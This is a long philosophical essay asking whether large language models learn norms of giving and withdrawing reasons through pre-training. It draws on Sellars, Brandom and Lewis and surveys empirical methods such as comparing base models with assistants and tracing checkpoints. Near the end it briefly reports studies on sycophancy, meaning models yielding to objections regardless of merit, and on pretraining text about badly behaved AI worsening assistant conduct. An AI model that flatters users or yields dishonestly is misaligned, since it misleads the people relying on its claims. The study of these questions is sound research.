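# Do large language models acquire norms of giving and asking for reasons through pre-training on human text?

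## The practice of giving reasons and the training of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of writing to predict how a text continues. People produced most of that writing, and they often argue in it. They make claims, ask each other for reasons, give reasons or fail to, and sometimes withdraw a claim. Philosophers call this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons, and hold that it is governed by norms. Someone who makes a claim should give a reason when another person fairly asks for one, and should withdraw the claim if they cannot answer an objection. Engineers don't write these norms into a model as rules, but a model might acquire them by learning to predict text in which people follow the norms, break them, and complain when others break them. Whether that happens depends partly on what models do and partly on what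 the norms are.

### The space of reasons

The idea behind the phrase goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, he argued that when we say somebody knows something, we place what she thinks in the "logical space of reasons", where a claim's standing depends on what its holder could say to justify it. He thought this was different from describing her, as we do when we say she has a fever.

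The usual illustration is a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may sort colours as reliably as a child does, but the child can also infer "it's coloured" from "it's red", will reject "it's green", and may say that the light is odd if somebody doubts her. Unlike the parrot's squawk, her word makes a claim that other claims could support or count against.

### Brandom's minimal model

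Robert Brandom (2025), in *Reasoning and Representing*, the handout to the first of his Pufendorf Lectures, describes a practice in which speakers assert and deny things by uttering declarative sentences. In doing so they express attitudes of accepting and rejecting, which are commitments that bind the speaker to the claim and to what follows from it. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as when someone announces on a whim that it will rain on Thursday. Other people can challenge the speaker's entitlement, and the speaker can try to defend it, in both cases by making further claims.

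The practice of giving reasons requires that some claims count as reasons for others and some as reasons against them. Brandom calls these two reason relations implication and incompatibility. He takes his definitions from the logicians Greg Restall and David Ripley. Below, Γ stands for a collection of premises and P for a single claim.

- Γ implies P when accepting everything in Γ and rejecting P is a position to which no one can be entitled. In symbols, Γ |~ P if and only if the position ⟨accept Γ; reject P⟩ is out of bounds.
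- Γ is incompatible with P when accepting everything in Γ and also accepting P is such a position. In symbols, the position ⟨accept Γ; accept P⟩ is out of bounds.

These definitions explain implication by which claims a person may and may not hold together, whereas logic textbooks normally define it by truth: the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Under these definitions, if accepting Γ rules out any entitlement to reject P, then anyone who accepts Γ is implicitly committed to P, even if they have never said or thought of P.

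The implications can hold because of what the sentences are about rather than their logical form. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) give the example "It is raining" |~ "The streets will be wet", which depends on what rain and streets are like. According to the slides, words such as "if" are useful because they let speakers say explicitly that one claim supports another. This matters for training on text because it means that people often write down reason relations that would otherwise stay implicit.

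Brandom gives a parallel account of the world to match this account of what people may hold, building on the work of the philosopher Kit Fine. In the parallel account, Γ implies P when no possible state of affairs combines something that makes all of Γ true with something that makes P false. So "you can't be entitled to that", said of speakers, corresponds to "it can't be like that", said of the world. Whether someone could master the norms for speakers with no contact with the world is a separate dispute, about grounding.

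### A bridge, an inspection and a crack

Two people, A and B, are standing at a bridge. A says the bridge is safe. B asks why A thinks so, and A answers that it passed its inspection in March. B then reports that a new crack has appeared in the main girder.

The reason relations here are ordinary ones. "It passed in March" implies "it is safe" in the way that rain implies wet streets. The implication fails once the crack is added. Most people would also treat the inspection and the crack, taken together, as incompatible with calling the bridge safe, at least until somebody has looked at the damage. The table shows the state of play after each move, with two possible endings.

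| Move | A's commitments | A's entitlement to "it is safe" | B's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calls the bridge safe | It is safe; a loaded lorry can cross | Stands by default | None |
| B asks why | No change | In question: A owes a reason | None |
| A cites the March inspection | It is safe; a lorry can cross; it passed | Rests on the inspection | It passed, if B lets this go by |
| B reports the new crack | No change yet | Lost unless A has an answer | It passed; there is a crack |
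| *Ending 1:* A withdraws | It passed; there is a crack | A no longer claims any | No change |
| *Ending 2:* A adds that an engineer measured the crack today and found it harmless | It is safe; a lorry can cross; it passed; there is a crack; it is harmless | Restored | It passed; there is a crack; it is harmless, if B accepts this |

A never mentioned lorries, but nobody could be entitled to call an ordinary road bridge safe while denying that a loaded lorry can cross it. By calling the bridge safe, A therefore also became committed to the claim that a loaded lorry can cross it. In the first ending, this second commitment ends when the first does.

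B's "why?" commits B to nothing, whereas speakers in Brandom's minimal model challenge each other by making claims. Strictly, then, only the report of the crack is a challenge, and B might have to defend it in turn. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom lets many claims stand until somebody has grounds to question them, which is why the first row gives A entitlement by default. Without some such rule, anyone could remove a speaker's entitlement to any claim by answering every reason with another "why?"

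After the report of a crack, A can withdraw the claim, defend it, or dispute the report ("that's a scratch in the paint"). A cannot grant the crack and just repeat that the bridge passed in March, because that reason has already been given and no longer supports the claim. The reason relations do not determine which of the available responses A should choose. Brandom insists on this point, which he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. An implication rules out certain combinations of attitudes, but working out what to believe next is a separate task. A person who finds that her premises imply something absurd may drop a premise instead of accepting the conclusion.

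The second ending, in which A loses entitlement and gets it back, is common in everyday reasoning. Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, gives the example of Tweety. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety can fly. We drop that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin, and return to it when we learn that Tweety has a jetpack. Schaefer argues that Brandom's account allows for the loss of entitlement but not for its recovery. If he is right, that is a fault in the theory, since people do recover entitlement this way. The definitions above at least do not rule out recovery, because they apply to each set of premises separately.

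### Keeping score

David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared keeping track of a conversation to keeping score in baseball. At any stage a baseball game has a score, which for Lewis is a list of seven numbers: each side's runs, the half, the inning, the strikes, the balls and the outs. The players' actions change the score, and the score determines what they may correctly do next. A conversation also has a score, which includes things like what everyone is taking for granted.

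Lewis also noted a limit to the comparison with baseball. A batter who strolls to first base after three balls has played incorrectly, and the count stays at three. Conversation is more flexible. Suppose B had said "the crack in the main girder is getting longer" to someone who had never heard of a crack. Unless that person objects ("what crack?"), both of them now presuppose that there is a crack. Lewis calls this accommodation. It means that silence can change what is presupposed, which is roughly why the inspection is added to B's column in the table when B doesn't object to it.

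Lewis supposed that people have some mental representation that changes during a conversation as the rules for the score require, and he defined the score as whatever that representation registers. He declined to say what the representation consists of. Brandom keeps the idea of scorekeeping, but his score records the commitments and entitlements that each speaker attributes to himself and to the others. Two honest scorekeepers can therefore disagree. If A thinks the crack is a scratch, A's and B's scores will differ from the fourth row on.

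### What pre-training rewards

Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how language models are trained in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model is a network with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. After "To be or not to", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "be". The training program then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next in the text would have had a higher probability.

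The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ it is

L = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the penalty for one token. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the actual token a probability of 1 incurs no penalty; at 0.5 the penalty is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The product of the probabilities in the formula is the model's probability for the whole text, so a low loss means that the model assigns the real text a high probability. Pre-training repeats this calculation over a corpus of websites, books, articles and computer code that often runs to trillions of words.

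The formula contains no terms for claims or reasons, but keeping track of them can lower a model's penalty. Suppose a written record of the conversation at the bridge has reached B's report of the crack, and A's next line is "Then I take it back". One model gives those words a probability of 0.2. Another gives them 0.02 because its internal states don't register which speaker vouched for the bridge, so it treats B as equally likely to have something to take back. The second model's penalty is higher by the logarithm of ten, about 2.3. These figures are invented, but a model does predict A's line better if its internal states carry the information that A made the claim, that A has already used the inspection, and that a crack in a girder bears on safety in a way that a crack in the toll booth window would not. Over a corpus with millions of arguments, these small reductions in the penalty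 add up.

Researchers have shown something like this for grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", a model must connect the verb with "keys" and not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Millière and Buckner report that modern models do this, and that when researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, it made errors in verb agreement. So the model was using that information, though nobody had programmed it to store it.

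Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, is a closer parallel to scorekeeping. As Millière and Buckner recount, researchers could read the board position off the model's internal states, and when they changed those states to flip one piece, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. These states resemble Lewis's score in that they depend on the history of play and determine what comes next. Later work suggests that the model works out the board with many local rules of thumb, some of which conflict, rather than a single consistent method. Othello also differs greatly from an argument about a bridge, because its rules are fixed and it has no accommodation.

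The training objective itself gives reasons for doubt. "Why?" tends to be followed by "because", and "you're wrong" by "no, I'm not", whatever the quarrel is about, so a model could predict quite well from habits of phrase while hardly tracking what each speaker is committed to. The loss also favours the likely reply over the proper one. If people on a certain forum nearly always dig in when corrected, the best prediction is that the next person corrected will dig in too. Training therefore rewards knowing how people treat the norms, including how they breach them. But people also protest breaches ("you said a minute ago that it was safe"), and a model that has to predict the protest needs to register what provoked it.

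A language model's training objective alone is weak evidence for or against its having learned to track commitments. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. This inference confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. Tracking commitments would lower the loss, but that does not show that any particular model has learned to track them, so one has to examine trained models.

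### Kinds of text and parts in a conversation

A's next line also depends on where the conversation appears. In the transcript of a public inquiry, A is probably a witness, who will answer in full sentences and not demand that counsel explain herself. In a forum quarrel, A may reply with an insult. In a textbook on reasoning, the conversation might stop after the crack, followed by a question for the student about what A should say. These texts belong to different genres, which are recognisable kinds of text with their own purposes and conventions. Genre changes what a good prediction is, even when every claim stays the same.

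Speakers and passages in a text have different discourse roles, such as questioner, witness, instruction or example. These roles affect who is committed to what. An engineer who writes "the bridge is safe" in a report commits herself to that claim, but when a logic book prints the same sentence as an example, nobody is committed to it. A model that could not distinguish these uses would mispredict what follows, because a reader might ask the engineer for an inspection certificate but would not ask the logician for one.

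A model that has only been pre-trained has no role of its own in the practice of giving reasons. Given the conversation at the bridge, it will write A's line, then B's reply, then A's next line, and perhaps a stage direction if the text so far looks like a play.

### Base models and assistants

Millière and Buckner describe such a model, called a base model, as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation. If asked whether a certain bridge is safe, it may answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if the first had come from a questionnaire.

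Public chatbots have also gone through post-training. Developers train the base model further on selected examples of requests and good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The most advanced models are also trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Millière and Buckner write that the selected examples teach the model "the format and norms of conversation". Post-training may teach the model these norms for the first time, or it may equally bring out something the base model already had and give the model one consistent role to play. We cannot tell from a chatbot's remark alone, such as "You're right, I withdraw that", which stage of training it came from.

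### What is in dispute

Philosophers who start from Brandom's account disagree about language models. Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that the space of reasons is open to any AI system that can give reasons and ask others for theirs, and that the great complexity of neural networks does not prevent this. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, counts models as participants because they adjust when someone corrects them and their outputs license some inferences and block others, but he denies that they treat their claims as commitments for which anyone could hold them accountable.

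Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, rejects even that much. He grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but he still calls the results simulations of assertion, arguing that matching a norm is not the same as following it. In his view, models have learned only statistical norms about which words go together. Taken alone, that claim comes close to the redescription fallacy, but he also argues that children, unlike models, learn to speak among people who treat them as answerable for what they say. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a model's output prompts people to keep score, but that only the people do so.

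Sambrotta accepts that chatbots produce most of the behaviour that impresses Leighton, so little of this dispute is about what they write. Suppose a base model is given the conversation at the bridge up to the mention of the crack, and writes a withdrawal for A. These philosophers could all agree about the words on the page and still disagree over whether anybody had withdrawn anything. Whether a base model would reliably write that withdrawal is a separate question for experiment, as is whether it would do so because of the crack or only because people in transcripts often back down.

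## What would count as having acquired a norm

A base model that writes A's withdrawal may or may not have acquired the norm of withdrawing indefensible claims, depending on what acquiring a norm requires. Philosophers use three standards for this, and those who seem to disagree about language models are often applying different ones.

### Three standards

Norm-conformity is the least demanding standard, since it requires only that behaviour match the norm, whatever produces the match. In the bridge example, the norm is that a speaker who cannot answer a fair objection withdraws the claim. A model that writes A's withdrawal conforms to this norm, but so does a parrot that happens to squawk "I take it back" just after somebody mentions a crack. A model fails the standard if it usually has A admit the crack and then repeat that the bridge passed in March. A single lapse would prove little,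 because people also breach norms they have.

Leighton defines norm-sensitivity as the capacity to track norms and adjust to them through learned patterns of behaviour. A norm-sensitive system changes its behaviour when somebody breaches a norm, but it need not understand the norm or recognise itself as subject to it. We can tell sensitivity from mere conformity only by varying the case. If A withdraws the claim that the bridge is safe because of the crack in the girder, then A should keep the claim when B reports a crack in the toll booth window. If B made the claim, B should be the one to withdraw it. A model that has A withdraw whenever B sounds displeased will conform in the original conversation and fail in these variants.

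Leighton's illustration shows why the variants matter. A user asks a chatbot what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and replies that he meant Paris, Texas. The chatbot apologises and describes the Texan town. Leighton takes this as evidence that models can repair a misunderstanding. It may be evidence of that, but a habit of apologising after the words "I meant" would produce much the same apology. It would help to know what the chatbot writes if the user instead says he meant Paris, France, which the first answer already described.

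Norm-responsibility requires much more. Leighton defines it as the capacity to recognise oneself as bound by norms, to own one's commitments and to be accountable for breaches. A responsible A still has obligations after the conversation ends. If she waved a lorry on ten minutes ago, she runs after it. If someone asks her about the bridge tomorrow, she doesn't call it safe again unless she explains what has changed. She understands that when she gives a reason, she is defending a claim of her own, and people can blame her if the lorry goes through the deck.

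Leighton denies that language models have acquired norms of giving and asking for reasons. In one example, a user corrects a chatbot that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia. The chatbot concedes that the capital is Canberra, but it might make the same mistake in a new conversation. Leighton concludes that it never really revised anything. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a woman with severe amnesia might also repeat her mistake the next day, and we would still think she meant it when she took her first answer back.

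Leighton has a better test, which doesn't depend on memory: show the system its own earlier reasoning for the opposite of its current conclusion. A responsible speaker would recognize that reasoning as her own, treat it as a constraint on what she may say now, and defend, revise or retract something until the two are consistent. Leighton thinks current models treat the earlier reasoning as just more text. He says the difference between sensitivity and responsibility is one of kind, which better training will not remove, yet he also limits his analysis to current designs. These claims are compatible if the distinction is conceptual but where a given system falls is a factual question.

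It is hard even to say whose commitments a base model would be taking responsibility for, because it has no role of its own in the conversation.

### Why following a rule isn't consulting one

A more definite sign of having acquired a norm might be the rule itself, stored somewhere and consulted when needed. This idea rests on what Brandom calls regulism, the view that to follow a norm is to consult a statement of it and do what it requires. The objection to regulism comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

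To apply the rule "withdraw any claim you cannot defend against a fair objection", A has to decide whether B's report of a crack is a fair objection. A second rule, that reports of structural damage are fair objections to claims of safety, might help. But then she has to decide whether this crack is structural damage, and if she needs a third rule for that, she will need a fourth to apply the third. She will never withdraw anything unless she can at some point treat the crack as counting against her claim, and act accordingly, without needing another rule. So a person must be able to follow some rules without consulting a further rule about how to apply them.

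Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, applies the regress to machines. Researchers in symbolic AI, an older approach, hoped to write out practical skills as programmed rules. Sambrotta replies that no program or other inner representation can make a machine's behaviour rule-following, because the representation would itself need interpreting. He borrows a comparison with reading from Wittgenstein. We find out whether someone can read by having him read, and only then could we work out which processes in his brain go with reading.

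A base model could therefore count as having acquired the norms of argument even though nobody programmed them into it. Reciting the norms is not enough, however. Any large model trained on logic textbooks can probably state when a speaker should withdraw a claim, but it may still have A stand by the March inspection.

The regress also counts against the popular objection that language models don't follow rules because they only compute probabilities. If inner workings cannot settle that a person is following a rule, it is hard to see how they could settle that a model isn't. The objection then has no more force than saying that a person doesn't follow rules because she only fires neurons. Sambrotta can accept this, because he thinks that rule-following depends on how speakers treat each other. But he then needs an argument about that treatment, and cannot rely on facts about computation.

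### Why behaving regularly isn't enough

Brandom rejects the view that following a rule means consulting one. He also rejects regularism, his name for the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way, because it leaves no room for mistakes.

Behaviour alone does not determine which of a person's acts are mistakes. Suppose A made ten claims that she could not defend, and withdrew all but the tenth. If her rule is whatever pattern her behaviour shows, then her rule was to withdraw such claims except on that occasion, and she followed it. We can call the tenth case a mistake only if we have already decided that the other nine set the standard.

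A spotless record doesn't show which rule A follows, because any finite record fits many rules. Suppose that in twenty conversations A withdrew whenever a confident inspector reported a real fault, and stood firm whenever a hesitant passer-by raised an unfounded worry. Every rule in the table fits all twenty conversations, and the rules differ only on the new cases.

| Rule that fits A's record | Conversation 21: a hesitant apprentice reports a real crack | Conversation 101: a confident inspector reports a real crack |
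|---|---|---|
| Withdraw when you cannot answer a fair objection | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Withdraw when the objector sounds sure | Stand firm | Withdraw |
| Withdraw when you cannot answer a fair objection, up to conversation 100; after that, always stand firm | Withdraw | Stand firm |

The apprentice is a useful test because A's response will eliminate at least one of the rules. But no number of tests will eliminate every rule of the last type, because the changeover can always come later. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this puzzle in 1982. Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 has acted in accordance with both addition and "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering problem, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to get a chosen result.

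A trained model is easier to deal with than A in one respect. Its weights are fixed and determine a probability for each possible next token after any text it can take in, so in principle one could compute what it would write in conversation 101. But even a complete list of what the model would write is only a longer record. It would include lapses as well as successes, and we would already need a standard to tell them apart.

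The pre-training loss does provide a standard, but that standard is agreement with the text. If a forum user in the text stubbornly stood by a claim, predicting that the user would honestly withdraw it would be a mistake by that standard.

### The argument that text can only register norms

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* builds a general argument from this mismatch, which Sambrotta summarises and endorses in his 2026 commentary. On this view, claims have content because people treat each other as committed and entitled to them, and treat what others say as correct or incorrect. When adults tell a child that she is wrong, they not only classify her remark but also treat her as committed to something and expect her to answer for it. She learns the norms of inference because people treat her this way.

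During pre-training, nobody treats the model this way. A program adjusts the model's weights to make a corpus more probable. The model may learn which words tend to follow which, but according to the argument, no amount of this knowledge adds up to understanding which conclusions follow from which premises. Later training with human feedback introduces correction, but on this view that is statistical too. The conclusion is that a model learns a different kind of norm, about which words go together, and doesn't learn the norms of inference even partially or badly, as a toddler might.

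Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) reach a similar conclusion from social theory in *Technohybridism*. They grant that text is not neutral data, because people's judgements about what is appropriate or admissible have already shaped it. They therefore describe training on it as "a statistical registration of a normatively structured linguistic environment", which they distinguish from acquiring normativity.

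They also give three signs that a regularity in a community's language has become a norm. People correct departures from it, expect it of each other, and write it into templates, style guides or marking schemes. In their example, teachers adopt a chatbot's phrases for feedback and then put them into the rubric for marking essays, so pupils who write differently now lose marks. On this account, the phrases became a norm entirely because of what the teachers did, not because of how often the chatbot produced them.

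Among people who argue in earnest, withdrawing a claim one can't defend has at least the first two marks. The corpus contains their protests as well as their withdrawals, so a model trained on it has some record of what people treat as a breach, although training on accounts of other people being scolded is different from being scolded.

### How a child learns

A three-year-old girl says that the stove is cold, and her father says, "No, it's hot." A few years later he will ask her how she knows, and later still he may complain that she told him she had checked. He is responding to what she said, and he lets odd but true remarks pass. He also expects her to act on the correction, if only by no longer saying that the stove is cold.

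Pre-training is less like this than the word "learning" suggests. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the next token of a text that somebody else wrote, so the model makes no remark for anyone to correct. If the text reads "The bridge is sound", training penalises a model that strongly favoured "safe" as the last word, as well as one that strongly favoured "unsafe", even though "safe" means nearly the same as "sound" here and "unsafe" means the opposite. If the text contains a falsehood, training makes the model assign that falsehood a higher probability.

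In his 2023 article, Sambrotta adds that holding someone to account requires sanctions. We blame a roommate who eats our leftovers, partly to stop him doing it again. Sambrotta argues that machines can't appreciate punishment or reward, so we can't hold them responsible, and so they can't get the training that rule-following requires. This requirement seems too strong. The usual sanction among speakers is mild. If A keeps insisting that the cracked bridge is safe, people stop taking her word about bridges, and this need not hurt her to count as a sanction. Whether anything similar could count as a sanction for a model depends on what answerability is.

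Child development also makes it hard to draw a sharp boundary between a trained habit and a norm. Leighton mentions a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want". Adults treat her as having made a request well before she could recognise herself as bound by anything. Nobody can name the day she becomes responsible for what she says. Even if responsibility differs in kind from sensitivity, children seem to move gradually from one to the other.

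### Replies to the argument

Children also learn through physical causes. The father's "No" is a sound wave that alters connections in his daughter's brain, and a neuroscientist could in principle describe the whole episode without using the word "wrong". If that description meant she had learned no norm, then nobody has ever learned one. The argument therefore has to rest on the fact that the father treats the learner as having made a claim and the training program doesn't, rather than on the mechanical character of weight updates.

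Sellars, who coined the phrase "space of reasons", also left room for training that comes before understanding. In a passage from *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), quoted in Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, he described what he called pattern-governed behaviour. Those who produce such behaviour do not intend its pattern. The pattern arises because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to behave that way and extinguished the tendency to depart from it.

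This differs from both regulism and regularism because it relies on another of Sellars's distinctions, between rules about what someone ought to do and rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour. The clock can't obey that rule, but its owner can act on it by setting the clock. Similarly, a small child ought to say "hot" of hot stoves, but for some years only her parents act on the rule. Her early words can already be correct or incorrect, though she doesn't understand why. A piece of chalk falls just as regularly, but her habit is different because she has it as a result of her parents having the rule.

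Pre-training partly fits this account. Training strengthens a model's tendency to write a withdrawal after an unanswerable objection because human writing shows that pattern. The pattern exists partly because people hold each other to the norm, so the norm helps to explain the model's habit. But parents reinforce "hot" because it is the right word, whereas training reinforces whatever comes next in the text, the forum user's stubbornness as much as the engineer's retraction. Any selection for correctness was done earlier, and unevenly, by the people who wrote and edited the texts.

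Sellars would not have said that a model with only habits had acquired a norm, either. He thought that mature speakers must come to grasp rules of action, as parents do when they train their children. His account shows that trained patterns can be the first stage of acquiring a norm, but not that they are enough.

The fact that a system has learned statistics also does not show that it has not learned norms. An actuary could report exactly how often bridge engineers withdraw a claim of safety after a new fault is found, and the engineers would still be following a norm. Likewise, a true statistical description of a model leaves open whether a description in terms of reasons is also true. Ruling this out merely because the training objective was statistical would be the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against.

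*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* therefore has to show that the description in terms of reasons fails, and whether it fails depends on what determines a model's output. If a model's withdrawals still track how much an objection damages its claim after we reword the conversation, replace the bridge with a ladder or a legal contract, and make the objector timid, then "It has learned which words go together" would be a poor summary of what the model has learned. That summary would be about right if the withdrawals tracked the objector's tone instead.

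### Where the argument goes through

This is a strong argument that pre-training cannot produce norm-responsibility. During pre-training, no one holds the model to account, and it takes no part in the conversations it learns from. If people confer standing on each other by treating each other as answerable, a model finishes pre-training with no standing. *Asymmetric Communication* takes this furthest, arguing that models generate candidate moves and humans determine what standing those moves have. On that view, the standing of a model's output does not depend on how developers trained the model.

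But a model could have the know-how without the standing. Imagine a woman who grows up abroad and spends years reading transcripts of the British House of Commons. She learns when a member must withdraw a remark, and she can predict the Speaker's rulings better than most members can, though nobody has ever called her to order. If she later moves to Britain and wins a seat, she gains a member's standing almost at once, but she will already have learned the norms from text.

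Defenders of the argument will reply that other people had already taught her to answer for what she says before she came to the transcripts. That is a fair reply, and I think it identifies the main point of disagreement.

The argument assumes that a learner must be raised among people who hold them to account before text can teach them any norm. Sambrotta's reason is that being held to account is what makes the norms of inference norms. Even if that is right, not everyone who learns a norm has to go through the practice that created it, as the reader of the transcripts suggests. That still leaves open whether a learner could start from text alone, and facts about how children learn do not settle it.

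This makes norm-sensitivity the most useful standard for judging pre-training. Conformity is too easy to achieve by luck or habit, and a system that nobody has yet addressed cannot have responsibility, almost by definition. The two sides also make conflicting predictions about sensitivity. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* denies that models are even partially sensitive to norms of inference, while Leighton thinks they plainly are. But his evidence comes from chatbots. He credits pre-training with patterns of inference, such as the step from "whales are mammals" to "whales are warm-blooded", but he thinks models learn to admit and repair errors largely through later training on human ratings. He could therefore be right about chatbots even if a base model would never retract a claim for the right reason.

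## How to separate the effect of pre-training from later training

A chatbot has gone through at least two kinds of training, and either could explain why it withdraws a false claim. Leighton credits the later one, because human raters tend to prefer answers that admit mistakes. But people also apologise in forums and on letters pages, and the model had to predict those apologies before anybody rated its answers. Nearly everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one, so we can't tell from ordinary use which stage produced the behaviour.

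### Comparing a base model with its assistant

The simplest method is to give the same test to a base model and to the assistant that developers made from it. If the base model passes, post-training wasn't necessary. If only the assistant passes, post-training may have taught the skill, or the base model may have had it all along and the test failed to bring it out.

Comparisons between base models and assistants are likely to mix the effects of training and prompting, because base models need different prompts. Chat software wraps each message in special markers that show whose turn it is, and a base model's training data may not have included them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish in response to chat-formatted prompts, so the researchers gave it plain questions and kept the chat format for the assistant.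 On prompts that invited introspection, the assistant used the word "philosophy" 34% of the time and the base model less than 9%. Because the models differed in both prompts and training, the gap can't safely be attributed to training alone.

Researchers can also prompt a base model with examples. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how researchers in 2021 got a base model to act as an assistant by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. This method is risky for testing a norm, because if one of the conversations shows the assistant withdrawing a claim gracefully, the base model may simply copy it. Safer examples would show the layout of a conversation and leave out the behaviour under test.

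The scoring can also favour the post-trained model. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared base models from the Llama and OLMo families with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions predicted text worse overall but did better on conversational phrases. A test that counts polite withdrawals of a claim but misses blunt ones, such as "Fine, close the bridge then", would therefore favour the post-trained versions.

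### What people do and what people approve of

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) took more care over prompts in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers and tested which model in each pair better predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends products to a buyer over twenty rounds and profits from every sale, whether or not the product is good. The negotiation game is about the price of a single item. The last group contains ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players choose separately between two options and each player's payoff depends on both choices.

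Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history of play up to a decision, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject". They compared models in pairs and counted a win for the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's actual choices. They discarded a pair when either model put too little probability on the permitted words, or when both predicted people badly. For contrast, they also tested the models on games that people play only once and on choices between lotteries.

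| Decisions to predict | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-option games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won the repeated games by nearly ten to one. They still won by about five to one when both models received the same prompt format, whether plain text or chat, so the prompts can't explain the result. In bargaining, post-trained models won the first round, before there was any history, by 61 to 32 but lost from the second round on by 82 to 4, so post-training had not simply damaged them.

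Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of, because raters reward fair and cooperative answers. People behave more in this way in a single decision than after several rounds with an opponent who has annoyed them. "Normative" in the paper's title therefore refers to behaviour that is approved of or recommended in game theory, and does not directly concern giving reasons.

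The result still matters because it fits the earlier worry that pre-training rewards predicting the likely reply over the proper one. It also bears on scorekeeping, since the buyer in the persuasion game must decide whether to believe a seller whose past recommendations turned out well or badly. Base models won by 14.5 to 1 when the seller knew the quality of the product, but only 2.3 to 1 when the seller didn't. Perhaps they make better use of the difference between an informed claim and a guess. But a model could predict that a cheated buyer will distrust the seller and stop buying without itself treating the seller as committed to what they said.

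### Watching a model during pre-training

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can run the same test on each checkpoint to see when a skill appears. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

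The researchers had each checkpoint write some text showing a trait and some showing its opposite. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a "persona vector", and adding it back while the model writes should strengthen the trait. Since base models don't reliably follow instructions, the researchers described a character called Alex who intends harm, and asked what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

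Usable trait vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, though the one for humour barely worked even by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints also changed the behaviour of the finished assistant, which suggests that post-training kept these directions instead of building new ones. Sycophancy is the trait closest to the norms of argument, since a sycophantic speaker gives in to an objection whether or not it is any good. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found sycophancy in the base model, so a chatbot's tendency to give in need not have started with human raters. In their experiments, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers weakened sycophancy.

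Checkpoints show when a trait became detectable, but not which documents it came from. To identify the documents, researchers can search a published corpus for passages that resemble a model's output, or estimate how far each document shifted the weights. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows that models prompted with the chat markers produced output resembling samples from the post-training data. If a chatbot withdrew a claim in words that closely matched such a sample, post-training would be the likely source. We would learn much less from finding no match, because a model that had learned to withdraw claims by training on many quarrels wouldn't need to repeat any of them.

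### Changing the corpus

The most direct experiment is to train two models that differ only in their training text. One could remove from one model's corpus every passage in which someone withdraws a claim, and see whether that model still produces withdrawals. This would be expensive, and it would be hard to do cleanly because withdrawals aren't labeled and people often back down by changing the subject.

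Adding documents is easier. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training data made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Pre-training can therefore shape conduct in ways that last through post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also tries to shape the assistant's character through the pre-training corpus. As developers adopt this approach, the label "base model" becomes less useful, because pre-training may already include lessons in good conduct.

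Developers may also include such lessons by accident. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. A base model that learns from the recent web will have been trained on many chatbot apologies. If the model then has A withdraw the claim about the bridge, it may have learned this from people or from an older chatbot that was post-trained to apologise.

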